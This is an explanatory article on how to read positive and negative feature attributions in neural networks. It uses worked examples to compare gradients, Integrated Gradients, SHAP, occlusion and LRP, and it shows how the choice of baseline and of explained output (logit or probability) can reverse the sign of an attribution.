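# What the sign of a feature attribution says about a neural network's prediction

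## What do positive and negative attributions state?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a loan application, into one or more numbers that serve as its prediction. Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a trained network. Each technique gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column) a number, called its attribution, which is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers published most of the techniques now in common use. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and some hope that a doctor who can see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis will know better when to distrust it.

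For several methods, a positive attribution means roughly that the feature raised the prediction compared with a particular reference input, and a negative one means that the feature lowered it. Readers commonly take the sign to show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, but this is wrong for the plain gradient, which is also widely used. Charts of the two kinds of attribution can look identical.

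### The explained output, the baseline and completeness

Every attribution concerns one number, called the explained output. A classifier has a score for each class, so the analyst must choose which score to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit of a chosen class, which is its raw score before softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses an output between 0 and 1, such as the class's probability.

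Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Few networks accept an input with a pixel missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They use a black image for object recognition, and for text they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. Other analysts use the average of the training data, or average the results over a distribution of baseline inputs. Changing the baseline or the output being explained can change the sign of an attribution.

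Write $f$ for the explained output, $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$. Many methods aim at a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions then sum to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, $f(x')$. (With a distribution of baselines, the average output replaces $f(x')$.) This constrains only the total, so methods can divide it among the features differently, and one feature can have a large positive attribution while another has a large negative one.

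A very small model is enough to compare the methods:

$$f(a, b) = 2a - 3b + 1$$

For the input $a = 3$, $b = -1$, the output is $6 + 3 + 1 = 10$. At the baseline $(0, 0)$ the output is 1, so a complete set of attributions must add up to the difference, 9.

### How each method arrives at its number

The slope is the partial derivative of the explained output with respect to one feature, at the given input:

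$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, the slope is 2 for $a$ and $-3$ for $b$. The formula doesn't use a baseline. Saliency maps, an early kind of heatmap for image networks, show the absolute value of the slope, so they would show 2 and 3 here and lose the sign.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

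This gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $a$ and $(-1) \times (-3) = 3$ for $b$, which sum to 9, as completeness requires. The method has a baseline even though the analyst doesn't choose one. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, class it as a fixed-reference method because it amounts to a straight-line approximation of the output with zero as its reference point.

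Occlusion is the most literal of the methods. It replaces one feature by its baseline value, runs the network again and takes the difference:

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow x'_i})$$

This difference is the effect of removing a single feature. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output from 10 to 4, so $a$ gets an attribution of 6. Setting $b$ to 0 lowers it from 10 to 7, so $b$ gets an attribution of 3.

Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travels. If $s_i(t)$ is the slope for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, the attribution is

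$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 s_i(t)\, dt$$

Sundararajan and colleagues average the slope because a network's output can flatten out. Their example is the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although this feature is the only reason that the output is 1 rather than 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so IG returns their product, 1. In the linear example the slope never changes along the path, so IG again gives 6 and 3. In practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum of 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions add up to the gap.

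Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $f(S)$ the explained output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order, so the formula averages this change over all orders. The example has two orders. If $b$ is added first, the output moves from 1 to 4, and if it is added second, the output moves from 7 to 10. Both changes are 3, so their average is 3.

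Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this idea under the name SHAP. SHAP starts from the average prediction, called the base value, and replaces absent features with values from the data. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from its own mean, here $2(3 - E[a])$ and $-3(-1 - E[b])$. If both features average zero, the SHAP values are again 6 and 3. Lundberg and Lee give the base value for this case as the model's constant term, which is correct only when the weighted means sum to zero, as they do when both means are zero.

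Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network and calls its attributions relevance. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. The explained output begins with relevance equal to its own score, and every other output begins with zero. LRP then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its total, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. A contribution whose sign is opposite to the total's receives a negative share, and a small number added to the denominator keeps the division stable when the total is close to zero. The example has only one layer, whose total of 10 consists of 6 from $a$, 3 from $b$ and 1 from the constant, and LRP assigns them those same amounts. According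 to Sarpong and Commey, the relevances sum to the output itself, not to its difference from a baseline. In the example, the output is 10 and the difference is 9, because the difference leaves out the constant's share.

All the methods that multiply by the input or subtract a baseline have now given 6 and 3. They agree because the model is linear, as Ancona and colleagues proved for gradient times input, occlusion, IG and the version of LRP above. The methods disagree on a product such as $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, an example from Sarpong and Commey. IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline give each feature half of the gap of 1. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either factor makes the product zero, and gradient times input also gives 1 and 1. These values sum to 2, so the occlusion figures are correct as removal effects but are not shares of the gap.

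### Three readings of a plus sign

In the linear example, $b$ has a slope of $-3$ and an attribution of $+3$ under every other method. Both numbers are right, but they support different claims, and a reader who sees only "b: positive" could take it to mean any of three claims.

A positive attribution can be read in three ways. The first is that the presence of the feature raised the output relative to the baseline. This is true of $b$, since the output is 10 with $b$ at $-1$ and would be 7 with $b$ at 0. The second is that a small increase in the feature would raise the output. This is false for $b$, since moving it from $-1$ to $-0.9$ lowers the output from 10 to 9.7. The third is that the feature is evidence for the class. Whether this is true of $b$ depends on what "evidence" means.

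In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) distinguish comparison from forecast by sorting methods into baseline-oriented and local ones. Under a local method, a positive value means that increasing the feature should increase the score in a sufficiently small neighbourhood of the input. The slope is the standard local method. Under a baseline-oriented method, such as IG or SHAP, a positive value means that the difference between the feature and its baseline value increases the score relative to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues had earlier called the two kinds local and global, but Iselborn and colleagues dropped "global" because it elsewhere refers to explanations of a whole model.

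*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes converting a local attribution into a baseline-oriented one by multiplying it by the input, or by the input's distance from a baseline, to estimate a change in the output. For $b$, this gives $-3 \times (-1 - 0) = +3$. If $b$ were $+1$, its slope would still be $-3$, but its attribution would be $-3$ instead of $+3$. In a linear model, slope and attribution agree in sign when the feature lies above its baseline and disagree when it lies below. So the sign of a baseline-oriented attribution depends on both the model and where the input lies relative to the baseline.

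| Method | $a$ | $b$ | What a plus sign means | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | +2 | −3 | A small increase in the feature raises the output | No |
| Gradient times input | +6 | +3 | Slope and feature value have the same sign | Only for linear models |
| Occlusion | +6 | +3 | Resetting this feature alone lowers the output | Not in general |
| IG | +6 | +3 | The feature's move from the baseline raised the output on balance, while the others moved too | Yes |
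| Shapley values | +6 | +3 | Adding the feature raised the output, on average over all orders | Yes |
| LRP | +6 | +3 | The feature receives a positive share of the output | Sums to the output itself |

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital in ten years as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, for investments of \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$. The slopes show that the next dollar would earn more in $x_2$. The contributions show that \$105,000 of the predicted \$115,000 comes from $x_1$ and \$10,000 from $x_2$. The two kinds of attribution therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders. They can also have opposite signs when an input is negative or the baseline is not zero.

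In trained networks, too, a feature's gradient and its contribution can have opposite signs. Koenen and Wright generated data from a known formula in which one feature, $X_1$, adds its own value to the outcome and has a mean of zero. Their network's plain gradient for $X_1$ was close to 1 throughout the test cases. But $X_1$ is negative in about half of them, where it lowers the outcome compared with $X_1 = 0$. The positive gradient in those cases correctly shows that raising $X_1$ would raise the prediction, even though the feature's contribution is negative. In further simulations with 200 networks, the correlations between gradients and the true contributions of continuous features were scattered around zero. The data had no interactions between features, so interactions cannot explain the mismatch.

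The confusion can also make correct slopes look wrong. One common test replaces features by baseline values, in order of their attributions, and checks whether the output falls early. When Iselborn and colleagues applied it to credit records and images of skin lesions, slopes scored hardly better than random numbers, even on linear models, where the slope describes small changes perfectly. In the running example, replacing $b = -1$ by 0 increases the feature, and the output falls by 3, exactly as the slope of $-3$ predicts. A test that ignores the direction of the replacement counts this correct slope as an error, because replacing a feature with a negative attribution is supposed to raise the output. Iselborn and colleagues' amended test multiplies the change in output by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the change in the feature.

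"Evidence for the class" is the loosest reading and probably the most popular. Iselborn and colleagues call positive values supporting evidence and negative values contradicting evidence, but add that the interpretation depends on whether the method is local or baseline-oriented. "Evidence" therefore has no meaning of its own here and has to be defined through one of the other readings. It is fair to say that the value $b = -1$ supports a high output compared with zero, but false to say that high values of $b$ support a high output.

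Readers can also be misled if they take "evidence" as a claim about the world. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, with a black image as the baseline. The edges of the lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones. The researchers took this to mean that the network relies on the boundary of a lesion. A doctor who read the negative interior as evidence of a healthy eye would be mistaken, since the lesion is itself a sign of disease.

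Negative attributions can still be informative about the network. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative attributions from an image of a handwritten digit, and the score of the target class rose, as the comparative reading predicts. But on Inception V3, a much larger image network, they found that gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly. Sarpong and Commey also cite an impossibility result under which no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so choosing a different method does not fully resolve the problem.

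### Heatmaps and bar plots

By convention, heatmaps usually show positive attributions in red and negative ones in blue, according to Ancona and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues do this for text, with grey for words with attributions near zero, but their retina image uses green for positive and red for negative, so red has opposite meanings within one paper. A saliency map uses absolute slopes, so it has no negative values to colour.

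The SHAP software draws two kinds of bar plot. For a single prediction, it draws a local plot of the signed SHAP values. In the example, both bars would be positive, 6 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, and the plot would not show that raising $b$ lowers the output. For many predictions, it draws a global plot in which each bar is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value, according to the SHAP documentation. If $b$ is $-1$ in half of the inputs and $+1$ in the other half, with a baseline of zero, its attributions are $+3$ and $-3$, and its global bar has length 3. That bar measures how much $b$ matters across the data, but doesn't show whether $b$ pushes predictions up or down. The order of the bars doesn't indicate sign even in a local plot, because SHAP sorts them by absolute value by default.

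Colour shows the sign of an attribution in some plots but not in others. In a force plot, which shows how the features move one prediction away from the average, red marks positive SHAP values and blue marks negative ones, according to the course page *shap force plots*. In a beeswarm plot, which draws a dot for each prediction, colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low, according to *plot.shapr*, the manual page for a plotting function in the programming language R. If red marks high values, $b = -1$ would appear as a blue dot even though its attribution is $+3$.

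## Can the choice of baseline or output reverse the sign?

Both choices can reverse the sign. A model with one feature shows how the baseline can do so. If $f(x) = 2x$, the output at the input $x = 3$ is 6. The attribution is $6 - 0 = +6$ against a baseline of 0, and $6 - 10 = -4$ against a baseline of 5, where the output is 10. With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, so IG and Shapley values both give these numbers. Both attributions are correct, because the output at $x = 3$ is higher than at $x = 0$ and lower than at $x = 5$.

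Moving the baseline to the other side of the input changes the sign of the difference $x - x'$ in the IG formula. In a nonlinear model, moving the baseline can also change the sign of the average slope. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the baselines $-2$ and $0$ are both below the input, but the attribution is $1 - 4 = -3$ with the first and $1 - 0 = +1$ with the second.

### Single baselines and background datasets

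A single baseline works well when the user already has a comparison in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of an applicant whose loan a model has rejected. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change, such as a missing diploma. They admit that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

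The analyst can average the attributions over a background dataset, a sample of inputs that often comes from the training data. If half of the sample has $x = 0$ and half has $x = 5$, the model $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$ gets an attribution of $+6$ relative to the first half and $-4$ relative to the second, for an average of $+1$. The average alone doesn't show that the two attributions are larger and have opposite signs.

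For a linear model, using the mean of the sample (here 2.5) as a single baseline gives the same $+1$. For other models, the average attribution over the sample and the attribution against the sample mean can have opposite signs. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ again, with a sample that is half $-2$ and half $2$. The attribution against either value is $-3$, so the average is $-3$. Against the sample mean, which is 0, the attribution is $+1$.

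Correlations in the dataset can also reverse a sign, depending on how the analyst fills in the absent features. One version of SHAP averages the output over only those rows of the data that match the input on the features already present. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to $f(x, y) = 100x + y$ with three equally common rows, $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Raising $y$ always raises this output. At the input $(1, 1)$, a baseline at the mean gives $y$ an attribution of $+0.33$, since 1 is above the average of 0.67. The matching version gives it about $-7.9$, because rows with $y = 1$ have a lower $x$ on average than the full dataset, which lowers their average output.

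### Zero, the mean and a black image

Zero is a common default baseline, but its meaning depends on the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) considers a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature and has learned that very low levels are dangerous. A zero baseline compares each patient with someone who has no blood sugar, which is rarely the comparison a doctor wants. A patient with a level of 0 would get an attribution of exactly 0 for blood sugar, although that level would be fatal. A patient with a normal level would tend to get a negative attribution, because the predicted risk is lower than at 0. If the baseline were the mean instead, and the average patient also had a normal level, the same patient would get an attribution near zero.

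Preprocessing can also change what zero means. Many analysts standardise each column before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero stands for the average patient.

With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even when the object itself is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts IG doesn't highlight. The baseline's colour also changes what the sign means. A positive attribution means that brightening the pixel raised the output on balance if the baseline is black, but that darkening it did if the baseline is white. In a linear model, every grey pixel with a nonzero weight therefore has opposite signs with the two baselines.

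Researchers have proposed several replacements for a single-colour baseline, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise, and an image with each pixel as far as possible from its actual colour. All have drawbacks. For example, blurring favours fine detail because it hardly changes smooth areas, and the image of farthest colours still contains the outline of the object. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, instead searches for the input at which the network's class probabilities are as even as possible. In Tan's tests on handwritten digits, the baselines that best matched a set of reference heatmaps were close to such inputs. But Tan made the reference heatmaps by combining the results of several attribution methods, so the tests measure agreement with those methods, which could share an error.

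*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) concludes that neither zero nor the mean is always a good baseline and that the choice should depend on the application. This seems right, since no property of the network determines which comparison a user needs.

### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens to attributions when the coding of the data changes and the network's behaviour stays the same. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from $-1$ to 0, and built a second network that cancels the shift. A unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is a constant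 called the bias. If the data shift by $m$, changing the bias to $b - w^\top m$ leaves the result as it was:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks have the same predictions, accuracy (98.3%) and slopes.

The plain gradient gave the same heatmap for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP and IG with a zero baseline gave a different heatmap for each. IG with a black baseline gave the same heatmap for both, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moved from 0 to $-1$ along with the data.

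They compared whole heatmaps and didn't count reversed signs, but the one-feature model shows how a reversal can happen. If we subtract 5 from every input and adjust the model to compensate, $x = 3$ becomes $-2$ and the model becomes $f(x) = 2x + 10$. The output is still 6, but the attribution with a zero baseline changes from $+6$ to $6 - 10 = -4$, because zero in the new coding is 5 in the old one. On MNIST, zero stood for black before the shift and white after it. After the shift, the white strokes of a digit equal the baseline and get attributions of zero, so the attributions of the black background add up to the whole difference in output.

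Kindermans and colleagues then added different amounts to different pixels. A checkered pattern changed the IG heatmap with the black baseline too. They also calculated a shift that would make the gradient times input heatmap show a cat, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmaps from gradient times input, LRP and IG with either baseline then showed a cat. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, passed all these tests.

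Tan objects that the comparison was unfair because the black baseline moved with the data and the zero baseline did not. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the pixels, the original IG heatmap came back. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same idea a requirement called affine scale invariance: attributions must stay the same when a change of units or zero point is applied to both the input and the baseline. IG meets this requirement, and so do Shapley values with a single baseline. Their example is temperature. A reading of $-5$ °C is 23 °F, so in a model whose output rises with temperature, a zero baseline gives a negative attribution in Celsius and a positive one in Fahrenheit. The sign changes because 0 °F is about $-18$ °C, a different baseline from 0 °C. If the analyst converts the baseline along with the reading, the attributions agree.

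Tan also reports that the original heatmap did not return after a cross-shaped shift, even when the baseline received the same shift. This is hard to reconcile with the IG formula. If the input, the baseline and the first-layer biases all move together, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path, whatever the shape of the shift. The discrepancy probably comes from how Tan set up the experiment.

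The objection successfully defends IG, because keeping the same baseline when the inputs are shifted changes the comparison that IG makes. It doesn't help an analyst who uses a zero baseline by default and doesn't notice that the preprocessing has changed. Kindermans and colleagues write that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but they don't regard this as a general solution.

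### Logit against probability

The baseline can stay fixed and the sign can still reverse if the analyst explains a different output. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between explaining logits and explaining probabilities. Softmax connects the two. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

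$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The denominator contains every class's logit, so a class can lose probability while its own logit rises. Suppose that three classes all have logits of 0 and so probabilities of 0.333. A feature then adds 0.5 to the first logit, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The first class's probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{1.649}{10.038} = 0.164$$

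The feature has an attribution of $+0.5$ for the first class's logit and $-0.169$ for its probability.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Write $\xi_c$ for the amount that the feature adds to the logit of class $c$, and $y$ for the class under explanation. The definition is

$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq y}\left[e^{\xi_k}\right]$$

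The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of $y$. The right one means that the exponential of this increase is smaller than the average exponential of the changes in the rival classes' logits, where each rival is weighted in proportion to its probability without the feature. In the example the two rivals were equally likely, so the average is $(7.389 + 1)/2 = 4.19$, which is above the 1.649 for $y$.

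Their Theorem 2 states that a weak positive contributor has a negative attribution for the probability of $y$, meaning that this probability is lower with the feature than without it. To prove this inequality, they write both probabilities using the softmax formula and cancel the term for $y$ that appears on both sides, which leaves the right-hand inequality of the definition.

The reason is easier to see in the odds of $y$, which are its probability divided by the combined probability of all other classes. Adding the feature multiplies the odds by $e^{\xi_y}$ and divides them by the weighted average of $e^{\xi_k}$ over the other classes, so the odds fall whenever that average is larger than $e^{\xi_y}$. In the example, they fall from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 1.649/4.19 = 0.197$, which corresponds to the probability of 0.164.

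The weights depend on the rest of the input, so the same feature can be a weak positive contributor in one case and not in another. If the second class starts with a logit of $-5$ instead of 0, its probability is close to zero, and adding 2 to its logit makes little difference. The same three additions then raise the first class's probability from 0.498 to 0.611. A feature can also lower a class's logit while raising its probability. With all logits at 0, a feature that subtracts 0.5 from the first logit and 2 from each of the others raises the first class's probability from 0.333 to 0.691.

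The proof treats the attribution as a removal effect and assumes that the analyst can represent the feature's absence perfectly. It therefore applies directly to occlusion. IG and Shapley values average over many intermediate inputs, so their signs may differ from that of a single removal. The theorem also doesn't establish how common such features are. Cai and colleagues use it to explain why pixels on the object can have negative attributions. They blame these negative attributions for misleading results in tests that retrain a network after removing features.

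One can argue for explaining either the logit or the probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduces DeepLIFT, recommends logits because probabilities level off near 1. Suppose a two-class model has the logit $x_1 + x_2$, with both features at 0 in the baseline. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost 1, and $x_1$ is credited with the whole rise of 0.5. With both features at 100, the probability is still almost 1, and each feature is credited with 0.25, so the contribution of $x_1$ to the probability has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

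The argument for explaining probabilities is that logits are partly arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a modified version of the image network VGG19 in which every logit receives the same extra amount, which depends on one corner of a late layer. For a photograph of a soccer ball, applying Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, to the logits gave a badly distorted map, while applying it to the probabilities gave the same map as before the modification. Such a change can also reverse signs. If the network in the three-class example subtracted 1 from every logit whenever the feature was present, the feature would add $-0.5$, 1 and $-1$ to the logits. Its attribution for the first logit would then be negative, even though the probabilities would be the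 same as before.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, proposes to remove the arbitrary part by subtracting a feature's average weight across all classes. In the example, the average addition is 0.83, so the first class is left with $0.5 - 0.83 = -0.33$, which has the same sign as the change in probability. The signs do not always match, because the correction averages the additions themselves, while softmax averages their exponentials. If the feature adds 0.5, 2 and $-3$, the corrected value for the first class is $+0.67$, but its probability falls to 0.181.

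### Differences between classes, and the loss

Another way to remove the arbitrary part is to explain the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Anything that the feature adds equally to both logits cancels in the difference $z_a - z_b$. For IG and Shapley values, the attribution for the difference is the attribution for $z_a$ minus the attribution for $z_b$, so the analyst can compute it from two existing attributions. In the example, the feature's attribution is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ for the first class against the second and $+0.5$ for the first class against the third, so the sign depends on which class the analyst compares the first with.

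Some analysts explain the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) writes in terms of the logits, with $y$ as the correct class:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A feature that raises the correct class's probability lowers the loss, so a negative attribution for the loss means that the feature favours the correct class. If the first class in the example is correct, the loss rises from 1.099 to 1.806, and the feature has an attribution of $+0.708$. With occlusion, the attributions for the loss and the probability always have opposite signs, but with IG they can occasionally have the same sign. This is because the slope of the loss is the slope of the probability multiplied by $-1/p_y$, which gives more weight to the parts of the path where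 the correct class is unlikely.

The loss also becomes insensitive when the network is confident, because its slopes with respect to the logits shrink in proportion to $1 - p_y$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, a paper on tracing a language model's behaviour to its training documents, recommends the negative log-odds of the correct class instead. The log-odds compare one class with all the others combined. They always move in the same direction as the probability, but they don't level off as it approaches 1.

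The table shows the removal effect of the one feature in the example for each of these outputs.

| Explained output | Without the feature | With the feature | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.333 | 0.164 | −0.169 |
| Log-odds of class 1 | −0.693 | −1.627 | −0.934 |
| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 3 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
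| Loss if class 1 is correct | 1.099 | 1.806 | +0.708 |
| Probability of class 2 | 0.333 | 0.736 | +0.403 |

The last row matters when the network makes a mistake. If class 1 is correct, the network wrongly predicts class 2. Explaining the predicted class gives the feature $+0.403$, and explaining the true class gives it $-0.169$. A developer who wants to know why the network chose the wrong class needs the explanation of the predicted class, or the difference between the two explanations. *diagNNose* (2020), which describes a software library for analysing language models, includes a real example. DistilRoBERTa had to complete a sentence whose subject required the plural verb "approve", but it gave a higher logit to "approves". The library splits each verb's logit into contributions from the words of the sentence. A word can contribute positively to both verbs, so the explanation of "approves"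 alone doesn't show which words made the model prefer it to "approve".

An analysis that stops at the logits may also miss components that suppress particular answers, according to *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes a language model's logits to its internal components.

### Negative values with two classes and with many

In a two-class model the probabilities sum to 1, so any decrease in one is an equal increase in the other. A feature with an attribution of $-0.2$ for "benign" has $+0.2$ for "malignant", and we can fairly call the negative value evidence for "malignant" relative to the baseline. The same holds for the difference between the two logits, but not for the separate logits, because a feature can raise or lower both.

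With more classes, a feature's attributions for all the probabilities still sum to zero under occlusion, IG and Shapley values. A negative value for one class therefore means that at least one other class gained, but you can't tell which from that value alone. In the example, the first class lost 0.169, the third lost 0.234, and only the second gained. If the feature had added 2 to the third logit and nothing to the second, the first class would still have $-0.169$, but the third class would have gained instead of the second. A negative attribution for a logit doesn't even imply that another logit rose, since the feature may have lowered them all.

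In examples from Cai and colleagues, the pixels with negative attributions in a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those in a 9 form a 4. They interpret negative attributions as evidence for another class that shares the feature. The shapes make this plausible for these digits, but an analyst can check it for the 7 by computing attributions for the logit of 7 minus the logit of 1. If the pixels favour 1 over 7, their attributions for that difference should also be negative.

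## Does a positive attribution mean that increasing the input would raise the output?

No, a positive attribution from a complete method such as IG or SHAP compares the input with a baseline. It doesn't show what would happen if the input increased from its present value, although many people read it that way. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks during operations, says a positive attribution means that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". A doctor could easily take this to mean that a higher reading would give a higher predicted risk.

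In a linear model, a feature with a negative slope gets a positive attribution when its value lies below the baseline. An analyst can correct for this by checking which side of the baseline the input is on. In a nonlinear model the corrected reading can be wrong too. Take

$$f(x) = x^2 - x$$

at $x = 1$, where the output is 0. Let the baseline be a distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, for example $-0.775$ and $0.775$ with equal probability. The average output over the baseline is $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$, so

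$$\phi = 0 - 0.6 = -0.6, \qquad f'(1) = 2 \cdot 1 - 1 = +1$$

Since there is only one feature, every complete method gives it an attribution of $-0.6$, but raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The input also lies above both baseline values, so the correction for linear models would wrongly predict that raising $x$ lowers the output.

The function falls until $x = 0.5$ and then rises. Its output at $-0.775$ is 1.375, far above its output at the input, and the comparison between these two outputs dominates the average. The attribution of $-0.6$ is a correct comparison with the baseline, but it reflects values of $x$ far from 1.

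### A test for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear, which include IG and SHAP. They treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst sees the attributions for an input and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising feature $i$ a little raises the output or that it lowers it. The analyst knows the input, the baseline and the class of models the network belongs to, but can't look inside the network or run it again.

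Let $h$ be the analyst's rule. It takes the attributions and returns the probability of answering "raises". The rule could simply follow the sign, or it could be a complicated function of all the attributions together. Write $F_1$ for the models in which raising the feature raises the output and $F_0$ for those in which it lowers the output. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr]$$

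The symbol inf means the lowest value over all models in the set, so each number is the worst-case probability of a correct answer. A perfect rule scores 1 on both, for a total of 2. An analyst who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, for a total of 1.

Theorem 3.3 states that, under two assumptions, no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better than this:

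$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Linearity matters for models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$. In such a model, the attribution of feature $i$ comes only from $g_i$, so completeness requires it to equal $g_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $g_i$ over the baseline.

The first assumption is that the class of models includes some that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Linear models don't meet this condition, since their slope is the same everywhere, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks meet it easily. The second assumption is that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of the input. If every baseline value lay inside that neighbourhood, the attribution would depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, which is what the analyst wants to know about.

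This is the impossibility result that Sarpong and Commey cite. It shows that satisfying completeness and linearity doesn't make an attribution informative about how the model behaves near the input. Their summary suggests that the requirements conflict, but IG and SHAP satisfy both.

### Two models with the same attribution

The proof rests on a construction, Theorem 3.4, in which models with opposite behaviour near the input receive the same attributions. A small version needs only one feature and one ReLU unit. Let the input be $x = 1$, the baseline 0 and the neighbourhood everything from 0.9 to 1.1, and define two models:

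$$A(x) = 0.6 - \tfrac{7}{9}x + \tfrac{16}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

$$B(x) = 0.6 - \tfrac{5}{9}x - \tfrac{4}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

Each model is a straight line up to $x = 0.9$, where the ReLU unit switches on and bends it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 (baseline) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output at 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Output at 1 (input) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
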